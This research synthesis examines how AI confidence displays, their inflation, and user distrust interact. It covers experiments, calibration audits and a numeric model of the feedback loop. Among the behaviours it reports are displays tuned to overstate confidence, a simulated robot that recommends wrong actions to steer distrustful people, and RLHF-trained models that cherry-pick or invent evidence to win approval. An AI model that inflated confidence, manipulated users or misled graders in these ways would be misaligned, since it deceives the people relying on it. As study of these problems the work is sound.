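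In an experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard a recorded adviser name a box, starting with "I think" or "I'm sure." Participants came to value accurate and well-calibrated advisers even when they were never told the correct answers. But this worked only when the advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants' own. When advisers and participants made the same mistakes, participants gave too much credit to advisers who agreed with them and were wrong.

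Agreement is a weak substitute for outcomes even when mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of the questions. With an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the figure is 58%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement, and someone who guesses at random would see no difference. Anyone who mistook the 66% for the better adviser's accuracy would underrate that adviser by 24 points, so judging by agreement is another possible source of the residual discount.

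Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that participants could not judge the assistant by whether it agreed with them. Participants were wrong on half of the early questions, and the assistant agreed with them on half. This may be why they learned so little when they weren't shown outcomes, while Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned something.

### How an AI's confidence affects users' own

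Inflation could also make people surer of themselves, which could lead them to reject good advice even if they never notice the inflation. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged about 80%, while the participants were right about 64% of the time.

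During the middle stage, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's average confidence, although they became no more accurate. Some of this change persisted after the AI was gone. The change was weaker among people who learned the outcomes as they went along.

About three quarters of participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so as their confidence moved toward the AI's, it moved further from their actual accuracy. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated also tended to reject more of its correct advice. Li and colleagues attribute this to people becoming too sure of their own answers.

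If so, an AI that inflates its confidence could lead users to discount its advice more, even if they took its figures at face value. The experiment did not test this, because the AI's confidence was about right and averaged the same for everyone. The link between calibration and rejected advice is also only a correlation.

### Distrust that outlasts the errors

Trust can stay low after an AI stops making confident mistakes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, then learned the outcome. After ten ordinary questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, all with stated confidence between 70% and 100%. For the remaining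 45 questions, the AI behaved as it had in the first ten.

People who saw the five errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for people who did not see them. They also judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 89%. Seeing five right answers given with too little confidence harmed people's bets less.

In further tests, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no clear effect, and the drop in bets was largest after five. Recovery was slow and partial. People who saw nine errors judged 84% of the last 20 answers correctly, up from 72% earlier in the game, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. People who saw no confident errors were betting 6.8 cents by then.

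Participants could bet that an answer was right or wrong, so the smaller bets show uncertainty about how to read the AI's confidence. They do not necessarily mean that people thought the AI was less accurate. In Li and Steyvers' equation, they could reflect a lower w rather than a lower b.

Some of this caution was also reasonable. Outside the bad run, every answer with a confidence of 70% or more was right. Someone who counted all answers at that level would typically have seen about three right and five wrong by the end of the bad run, and about 14 right and five wrong by the end of the game. That record suggests a reliability of about 74%, and participants could not have known that the fault was gone.

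Distrust also spread to answers that had never been misleading. When Dhuliawala and colleagues limited the confident errors to either maths or trivia questions, bets on the affected type fell by 0.9 cents and bets on the other type fell by 0.5 cents. An AI that overstates its confidence on one subject could therefore lose trust on subjects where its confidence is accurate. Warning users may not prevent this. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that warnings made people better at noticing miscalibration but lowered their trust, even in an AI that understated its confidence.

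A discount can therefore remain even if people never subtract more than an AI's record justifies. If the vendor of the hypothetical diagnostic aid restored the honest 70% display, doctors who remembered the inflated figures might keep marking it down for some time. The vendor would again see doctors passing up good suggestions in the usage records, which is what originally led it to inflate the figures.

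## Systems tuned to a user who discounts

Vodrahalli and colleagues made much the same kind of adjustment as the vendor in the invented example, but they calculated it, whereas the vendor guessed how far to raise its figures. They recorded how people responded to advice, trained a model to predict those responses, and used it to search for the confidence display that would lead simulated users to the best final answers.

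### Fitting a display to its users

The team first collected data from 49 to 79 people on each of four tasks. Each person answered 32 either-or questions, such as which of two periods a painting came from or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were, then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice.

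| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 55.7% |
| Sarcasm in a comment | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 34.7% |
| Income from census data | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 47.5% |

Participants earned a bonus for being confident and right. But the formula as published counts only their first answer, which would have left them no financial reason to use the advice well.

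Because people changed their response only about half the time, the model of the user has two stages. A small neural network estimates the probability that a person will react to the advice, and a second estimates how far their answer will move if they do. Both networks use the person's initial confidence, the advice's confidence, whether the person and the advice agree, and personal details such as age and education. People were most likely to react to advice that was confident and wrong, since most first answers were right and such advice contradicted them.

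The display function then decides what confidence to show:

shown confidence = sigmoid(sign(A) × (α|A| + β))

Here A is the advice's original confidence in log-odds, and the sigmoid converts log-odds back into a probability. The sign of A indicates which answer the advice favours, so the display never changes the recommendation. The number α scales the confidence, and β adds a fixed amount to it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original figure.

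If α stays at 1 and β rises to 1, advice barely better than a coin toss appears at 73%, and nothing appears below that. An original 60% becomes 80%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. Setting α to 2 and β to 0 instead doubles the log-odds, so 70% appears as about 84%. The invented doctor halves the log-odds and reads it as 70% again.

Vodrahalli and colleagues chose α and β by gradient descent. They passed the recorded advice through the display function, predicted the modelled user's final answer and applied a penalty that was larger when the modelled user gave the right answer less probability. They then adjusted α and β slightly to reduce the average penalty. They repeated these steps many times, keeping the model of the user fixed. The resulting curve jumps sharply at 50%, which means that β was large and even very uncertain advice appeared fairly confident. Everyone who saw the tuned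 display saw advice adjusted by the same curve.

### What the tuned display achieved

In simulation, the tuned display raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the advice was right 79% of the time, and by 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and randomly showed each one either the original or the tuned confidence. Accuracy and confidence rose on nearly all the tasks. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts the accuracy gains at about 2 to 6 points.

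The same curve worked on people in the UK, where it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. Each task had 50 people, split into two groups of roughly 25, so chance alone would often produce a gap of 1.7 points. Across both countries, the accuracy gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

Much of the benefit arose because the advice was more accurate than the unaided participants on every task. When a person and an adviser disagree on an either-or question, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes were independent, the advice would have been right in about 84% of disagreements over paintings but only 57% over sarcasm. Pushing people toward the advice therefore helps a lot with paintings but only a little with sarcasm.

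A further test with 100 people suggests that the push toward the advice mattered more than the information in the confidence figures. On the painting task, one group saw every recommendation at the same, nearly certain level, so the display did not show which advice was stronger. Their final accuracy was 81.5%, close to the 82.7% of people who saw the tuned display and above the 79.2% of those who saw the original figures. The groups were small, but none came near the 90% they would have scored by always following the advice.

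Some of the added confidence may also have been justified. An average of many people's answers is often less confident than its accuracy warrants, because wrong answers pull it toward the middle. The advice's expected calibration error of 0.074 is consistent with some underconfidence. The researchers had also told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time. If they said the same in the later tests, they understated the accuracy of the advice on paintings by ten percentage points.

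The gains in people's confidence are harder to interpret. The measure adds a person's confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when wrong, so anyone who is right more than half the time can, on average, raise their score by always claiming to be certain. The measure is not a proper scoring rule, so a higher score does not show that people had a better sense of when they were right.

### Users who could not learn

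These experiments left out the human half of the loop, in which users notice that the AI overstates its confidence and start to discount it. Participants knew the advice's approximate overall accuracy but never learned whether any particular recommendation was right, so they could not discover that the tuned confidence figures were too high. Vodrahalli and colleagues also modeled users as responding to confidence in the same way however long they saw the inflated figures. They acknowledge that real users may adapt, and that changing the AI's confidence may affect how users do so. They also acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, that they did not test experts, and that the method is not suitable for practical use.

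If participants had seen outcomes, they would probably have begun to discount the figures, as Li and Steyvers' participants did within 50 trials. With α and β both at 1, recommendations shown with 86% confidence would be right only 70% of the time. A user who worked out the pattern could undo it exactly by subtracting 1 from the log-odds. Any remaining discount would then apply to the corrected figure, so the display would lose its advantage.

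Designers who refitted the user model at that point would find that users now needed a larger β. Repeating this would gradually make the figures meaningless. With β = 3, original confidences from 50% to 90% would appear as 95% to 99.5%, and a display that rounded to whole percentages would have only five numbers to cover that range. Nobody appears to have tested repeated refitting with real users.

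Feedback on outcomes would also have shown participants that the AI's advice was right on 90% of the paintings, while they were right on 64%. That might have corrected much of their underuse without inflating the AI's stated confidence. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a tuned display would work better than an honest one with feedback.

### A robot that plans around distrust

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person whose trust in a robot changes as they search 15 sites for threats together. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes extra time, and going without it risks injury. The robot chooses its recommendations to minimize the expected total of lost time and injury over the remaining sites, taking into account how each recommendation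 will affect the person's trust.

In this model, trust is the share of the person's experience with the robot that has been good. A correct recommendation adds 10 units of good experience, and an incorrect one adds 20 units of bad experience. The probability that the person follows a recommendation equals their trust. The researchers compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. Under "disuse", the person relies on their own judgment. Under "reverse psychology", the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

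Reverse psychology makes strong distrust useful to the robot. A person with trust of 0.8 follows a recommendation 80% of the time, and a person with trust of 0.2 does the opposite 80% of the time, so the robot can steer both equally well. At 0.5, the person's choice is random, so the robot gains by moving trust in either direction, and lowering it is faster because mistakes count double. The robot's best plan is then to recommend the wrong action to a distrustful person, who will probably do the right one. When the recommendation proves wrong, trust falls further, and the person becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. Under disuse, the robot had no reason to do this because a distrustful person would ignore its recommendation.

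Guo and colleagues tried to remove the manipulation by giving the robot an extra reward whenever its recommendation matched what the person found at the site. The reward started at about 30 points and shrank to almost nothing by the last site, while the loss at a single site ranged from 6 to 110 points. With this reward, the robot made straightforward recommendations in most situations, even when trust was slightly below 0.5. It still manipulated a distrustful person at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain.

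With an accurate robot, starting trust of 0.33, and a person who did the opposite of what it recommended, the reward raised the average cost of a mission from 768 to 833. When the robot's model assumed the person would do the opposite but the person used their own judgment, the reward lowered the cost from 809 to 763. A robot that had assumed disuse from the start would have lowered it to 711. Manipulation therefore reduced the cost only if the robot's model of the person was correct.

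No people took part in the simulation, and few users are likely to consistently do the opposite of what a machine recommends. The robot also doesn't state any confidence in its recommendations. The simulation is still relevant to inflated displays of confidence, because it shows that a system can arrive at misleading advice simply by optimizing results for a distrustful user. The simulated person's trust responds to bad recommendations, but the person never suspects that the robot is making them on purpose.

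Designers chose the size of the extra reward by judgment. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced that reward with one based on the change in a trust score from each round to the next. Over a whole mission, these changes cancel out except for the starting and final values, which lets designers limit how much task performance the robot gives up for trust. The proof still assumes that the way the person responds is fixed.

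### Correcting a general misreading of probabilities

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) later tuned displayed probabilities to a more general human tendency. According to prospect theory, people making risky choices treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values used in the study, people would treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. The researchers calibrated a model's forecasts, then exaggerated them to offset this tendency, so that a true 80% appeared as roughly 90%.

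They tested the method with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of possible rain, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Decisions followed the exaggerated forecasts more closely than the calibrated ones, and calibration alone made little difference compared with the model's raw output. Reported trust did not differ between the versions.

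This is better evidence than the earlier experiments gave that tuning can survive feedback, but it covers only a short period. Twenty cases spread from 0% to 100% include only a few forecasts near 90%, too few for a person to notice that such forecasts come true only 80% of the time. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely decisions tracked the forecasts, not whether the decisions were better, so people who followed the forecasts more closely may still have cancelled too many picnics.

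### The argument over deliberate miscalibration

The best argument for tuning is that a display should be judged by what its users come to believe. If a doctor reads an accurate 70% as 60%, showing a higher figure would lead the doctor to the correct belief. Stanford HAI reports that people in Vodrahalli's experiments changed their answers far more often when advice came with 80% to 90% confidence than with 60% to 70%. James Zou, the senior author, argues there that developers should train AI directly to improve its users' performance. Overconfident advice will sometimes mislead people, but they also make mistakes when they ignore good advice that sounds uncertain.

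This argument depends on knowing how each user reads the figure. A curve fitted to the average user would mislead a doctor who takes 86% at face value when the true figure is 70%. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the ideal display would depend on the individual and could sometimes show less confidence than the AI has. But individual trust is hard to infer. Srinivasan and Thomason estimated it from each user's interactions with an assistant, and their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust users reported.

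Users also need confidence figures to decide what to do next, not only which answer to accept. A doctor might order another test whenever a diagnosis is less than 80% certain. If the system shows 86% instead of 70%, the doctor might accept a correct diagnosis they would otherwise have doubted, but might also skip the test that would have caught a wrong one. Measuring only how many answers are right in an experiment would not reveal this harm.

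Tuning also lets designers influence people without their knowledge. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a model of how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations, then used it to alter the explanations, which showed how much each factor had supposedly contributed to the AI's answer. When they aimed for better decisions, people's accuracy rose on three of four tasks. When they pushed people toward biased decisions, such as predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, decisions became less fair on some measures. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the ordinary ones. Users could not tell the helpful version from the harmful one, so they had to rely on the designer's good intentions.

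Designers can also encourage people to use good advice without inflating its confidence. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) changes the model instead of the display. Its training method gives up some accuracy on cases where the model is unsure in return for more high-confidence predictions that are also more accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant gave its reasons when a user's trust was low. In a test with a small language model, users with low trust rejected 44% of its correct answers when it gave reasons and 65% when it did not. In a separate test, a message claiming that the AI was thinking for ten seconds did not help.

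The appeal of tuning also depends on how far ahead the designer plans. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyzes an assistant that chooses which information to show someone who learns over time. It can show information the person already knows how to use, which helps now, or more informative material that the person will use badly at first. The more weight the assistant gives to the future, the more it favours the informative material. By the same reasoning, a vendor judged on next month's usage has more reason to inflate its confidence figures than one that expects to advise the same doctors for ten years.

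*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* defends deliberately understating an AI's confidence to teach novices, but rejects doing so covertly. It proposes that designers keep the calibrated figure available and disclose any adjustment. Disclosure would largely defeat the purpose of an inflated display, since a doctor who knows that 86% means 70% can read it as 70%. It could also reduce trust, as warnings about miscalibration did in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*.

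## Inflation that arises in training and in conversation

A vendor that adjusts a confidence display on purpose can disclose what it did, but a language model can come to overstate its confidence without anyone deciding that it should. Developers train models on people's ratings, and raters may mark down answers that sound unsure. A model may also start to sound more certain during a conversation because the user has objected, so the spiral could occur without a vendor adjusting anything. There is fairly good evidence that training can inflate confidence, though much of it comes from old models, and much less evidence that a user's doubt can.

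### Raters who dislike hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. The models rarely stated their confidence unprompted. When the prompt asked for their certainty or reasoning, they used confident phrases such as "I'm certain" in 20% of answers and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" in 14%. Only 53% of the answers with confident phrases were correct.

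AI's overstated confidence seems to come from training on human feedback. GPT and Llama 2 models without this training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while models with it did the reverse. To see why, Zhou and colleagues had an open-source reward model score differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, confident phrasing 0.82 and hedged phrasing −1.86.

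Reward models of this kind usually treat the difference between two scores as the log-odds that a rater would prefer the first answer. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged phrasing would then mean a 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain statement. The human comparisons used to train the reward model were far less one-sided, with hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters disliked hedging but did not favour confident phrasing.

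Some of this contrast comes from the test, because the replies about capitals differed only in wording, while the texts that people compared could differ in many other ways. Even so, raters' mild dislike of hedging can become a large penalty in the reward. Training on that reward would teach a model to drop its hedges, even on answers that are probably wrong.

A model can overstate its confidence without explicitly exaggerating, just by leaving out hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look up the answer. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on confident phrases, but on hedged replies only about 10% of the time. A plain answer like "It's Nouakchott" therefore sounds nearly certain whether the model's chance of being right is 55% or 99%.

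Overstated confidence can affect users even after it stops. In a 50-round game with feedback, one group saw five wrong answers phrased confidently during the first 20 rounds. In the remaining 30 rounds, where the phrasing was accurate, they made the right choice 86% of the time. People who had instead seen five right answers phrased with hedges recovered to 98%. Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game showed a similar difference.

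### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how a model changes when it learns from approval on questions people find hard to check. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgments. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to check each answer against the story. Training raised the share of answers evaluators approved by 6 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. With a more general reward model, the acceptance rate for such wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

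The trained model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the stories or invent it. Wen and colleagues measured how convincing its answers were, not how much confidence it stated, so their results concern a behavior closely related to inflation.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was never given the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on whether an argument sounded good. In a rerun with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The rerun did not include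 human evaluators. It also covered only the general reward model, not the one behind the 65.1% figure, although that reward model had not been given the stories either.

The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore best read as what can happen when neither the model nor its grader can check the answer, and it is not a good estimate of what ordinary training does. Some real ratings come close to this condition, such as those people give to advice on a subject they know little about.

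Users' distrust could also affect training through their ratings. If people who distrust an AI rate hedged answers especially low, the next version will hedge less, and people who notice errors it didn't flag as uncertain will trust it less. This spiral would develop slowly, over successive versions. Neither Zhou nor Wen tested whether distrust changes how people rate hedges. Developers can discourage overconfidence by including a proper scoring rule in the reward.

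### How well calibrated recent models are

Models have changed a great deal since those experiments. In September 2026, Sánchez audited a leading model from each of six labs (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). The models answered 41 questions about a synthetic collection of finance and insurance documents, usually three times each, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. They had only the files containing the evidence in the "clean" condition, but had to search the whole collection in the "buried" condition. Most of the models also took a simpler quiz on reading charts. The table shows the results for the model whose confidence varied least and the one whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones.

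| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Documents, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Documents, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Fable 5 | Charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Fable 5 | Documents, clean | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Fable 5 | Documents, buried | 88.2% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% on all three tasks, which was accurate for the charts and 16 to 19 points too high for the documents. In the clean condition, its stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 answers. A user who knew this could trust all of its answers a little less, but could not use the confidence figures to identify the wrong ones.

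Fable 5's average confidence also stayed near 90% whatever the task. This made it underconfident on charts, close to calibrated on the clean documents and about 10 points overconfident on the buried ones (8 points excluding the four wrong answers that had no stated confidence). Its confidence in individual answers was more useful than the average. On the clean documents, it was right 95% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90% or more, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%.

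These results come from a small set of questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date or an amount in an unexpected format, so the models were probably right somewhat more often than the table shows. When documents were buried, 72% of the wrong answers across all six labs had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

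ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 slightly older models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. These ranged from mental arithmetic to facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, when stating 50% for every answer would have earned it 0.25.

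The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it is not enough on its own to detect inflation. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time, so varying its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. To look for inflation, ffrench-Constant and colleagues subtracted accuracy from average confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

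Current training methods therefore do not lead every model to overstate its confidence. Within a generation, larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A user who has learned to discount one model's confidence figures may be wrong to apply the same discount to another model or to its next version.

### What counts as inflation in response to doubt

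A model that always states 98% can make users sceptical, but it is not reacting to their scepticism. Suppose an AI is 80% confident that a contract clause is enforceable, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." Several different faults are possible:

- If such answers are right only 65% of the time, the AI was overconfident before the user said anything.
- If the user cites a court ruling against the clause and the AI ignores it, the AI is being stubborn.
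- If the AI reverses its answer merely because the user objected, it is giving way.
- If the AI repeats its answer and now states 95%, having found no new evidence, it has inflated its confidence in response to doubt.

Only replies that overstate the AI's confidence are part of the spiral. If the AI gives way to an objection instead, the user may also trust it less, but because it seems unreliable rather than boastful. An AI's confidence can drift for reasons other than doubt, so to show that a user's doubt raised it, an experiment would need to compare conversations in which the user objects with equally long ones in which the user asks something neutral.

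### Debates and longer conversations

The rise in confidence from about 73% to 83% in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* looks like inflation under opposition. Confidence also rose from 64% to 75% when models debated copies of themselves, so the rise wasn't only due to stronger models expecting to beat weaker ones. Even when the instructions said each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the average estimate rose from 50% to 57%.

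But the models were estimating their chances of winning a debate, not of being right. They also gave these estimates privately, so they were not trying to convince a doubtful listener. When each side could see the other's estimates, confidence rose by about 11 points, no more than it did in private. Every debate had an opponent, so the rise may have come from writing repeated speeches for one side rather than from hearing objections.

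Agreement may raise confidence more than opposition does. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answers did not become less confident, but those that switched to their opponent's answer often became much more confident.

Longer conversations do not generally raise a model's confidence when nobody objects. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* found that, over five turns with neutral follow-up messages such as requests for more detail, one model became less confident and two barely changed.

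But the averages cover only 15 questions per model. On factual and technical questions, the models started at 98% to 100% confidence, which left almost no room for an increase. A rise from 98% to 99.9% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 90%, yet it adds less than two percentage points to an average. Studies that report changes in percentage points could therefore miss inflation in models that already sound certain.

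Opposition can also lower a model's confidence too much. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was, showing Gemma its own first answer in some cases and hiding it in others. Seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to change it. Gemma switched 13.1% of the time when the answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

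Yet Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence to 56%. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence more than the rule would, after they accounted for the boost from seeing its own answer. The two tendencies can explain why the same model seems stubborn in one exchange and easily swayed in the next. However, the researchers calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities, not from anything it told a user.

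### Replies to users who object

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated users who challenged an answer. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false," and some questioned the AI's competence or its right to give advice. The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while an old 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

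Polite language did not reliably show whether a model had changed its position. The models apologized in a third of replies but kept their original claim in 59% of those. When users challenged health advice, 57% of replies referred them to an outside authority, such as a doctor.

Many of the replies thus moved in the opposite direction from a spiral, but Alnasser and colleagues could not have detected one with their categories, because they would count a reply as "maintained" whether it repeated a claim calmly or more forcefully. Keeping a claim is also not necessarily stubborn, since the original answer may have been right.

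Some models can be persuaded to abandon correct answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six older models to accept false answers over up to four rounds. On general factual questions, GPT-4o-mini resisted in 84% of cases and the small Llama 3.2-3B in 4%. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini resisted in only 43%. Asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to make them more resistant.

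They also retrained models on examples in which the models had given in to users. GPT-4o-mini then resisted almost every attempt to sway it, while the Llama models barely improved. However, training a model only on examples where the user is wrong may also make it resist valid corrections.

A model can change its answer without changing its stated confidence. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested recent models on spatial and physical reasoning, then challenged their answers, for example by asserting another answer three times in identical form. Many answers changed, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 8 percentage points. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence went from 98.2% to 97.8%. A user who talked such a model out of a correct answer would see about the same confidence in the wrong one. That gives users a good reason to distrust the stated confidence, even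 though the model did not inflate it in response to their doubt.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to isolate the effect of doubt. Tran gave small open models different follow-up messages after the same first answer. Some messages asked for the answer again or agreed with it, while others objected and supplied either the correct answer or a false one. On Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked again or supplied the correct answer. The number of turns affected stated confidence more than what the user said. But the probability the model assigned to its own wording often rose on the same turns, so a display based on that probability could show rising confidence while the model's stated confidence fell.

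Tran also tested bare objections, such as "I think that's wrong." These sometimes caused models to abandon correct answers but almost never fixed wrong ones. Asking again fixed two of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once, while supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. A user who suspects a mistake but doesn't know the right answer may therefore gain little by pressing the model.

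The clearest example of a model becoming more insistent when doubted is still GPT-4's behaviour with the consultants, which Walsh describes. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and saw GPT-4's tactics build up over repeated challenges, ending in combined appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The commentator Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, nobody can say whether GPT-4 became more insistent than the evidence supported.

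Many of the consultants had also asked for clarification or justification, and a model that responds with more reasons is doing what the user asked. But users may take a longer and more forceful defence as a sign of greater certainty. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study took even a plain "It's Nouakchott" as certain, so a model could seem more confident to users without stating a higher figure.

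## A model of the loop, with numbers

The experiments described so far mostly changed one side of the loop at a time. A small model can show what might happen if both sides kept adjusting. It is an illustration made for this report, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose an answer has some true chance of being right. The AI multiplies the true log-odds by exp(a) before stating them, and the user multiplies the stated log-odds by exp(−d):

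stated log-odds = true log-odds × exp(a)

user's reading = stated log-odds × exp(−d)

Here a measures how much the AI inflates its confidence, and d measures how much the user marks it down. The user's reading is right whenever a = d. The model uses the straight-line equation that Li and Steyvers fitted to people's readings, with baseline trust fixed at 0 and sensitivity equal to exp(−d).

The two sides then take turns. In each round, the AI adjusts to the user's last markdown, and the user adjusts to the new inflation:

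a = g × (last d)

d = h × a + r

The AI makes up for a share g of the user's markdown, and the user removes a share h of the AI's inflation. The residual discount r is the markdown the user would apply even to an honest AI. "The AI" can stand for a vendor changing a display or a developer retraining a model, so a round might last as long as one version of a product.

### Where the loop settles

Putting the user's rule into the AI's gives the inflation in each round from the inflation in the round before:

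new a = gh × (old a) + g r

If gh is below 1, the loop settles at the value of a that reproduces itself:

a = g r / (1 − gh)

Each round then multiplies the distance to that value by gh. If gh is 1 or more, a sceptical user and an AI that responds have no such resting point, and the inflation grows without limit.

In this example, an answer has a true 70% chance of being right, and the user keeps 0.8 of the stated log-odds, so r = 0.223. Both sides adjust fully (g = h = 1). The AI starts out honest and states 70%, which the user reads as 66%. The AI then raises its figure to 74%, and the user, still applying the old discount, correctly reads it as 70%. Once the user notices the inflation, they remove all of it, apply the residual discount again, and are back to reading 66%.

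The same thing happens in every later round, as the stated figure rises through 74%, 79%, 84%, 89% and 93%. Each increase works until the user adjusts and again interprets the stated figure as 66%. The doctor in the invented hospital was in the same loop, but with a larger residual discount (r of about 0.69), so the vendor's figure rose faster.

If each side makes only 80% of the correction (g = h = 0.8), the stated figure rises through 73%, 76%, 77%, 78% and 79% and settles near 80%, which the user reads as 68%. Ten points of inflation therefore produces a lasting gain of about two points in the user's reading.

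The table shows where the loop ends for the same answer and the same residual discount under other settings.

| Share of the markdown the AI makes up for (g) | Share of the inflation the user removes (h) | Stated confidence | User's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 70% | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 74% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 89% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 93% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | rises without limit | 66% |

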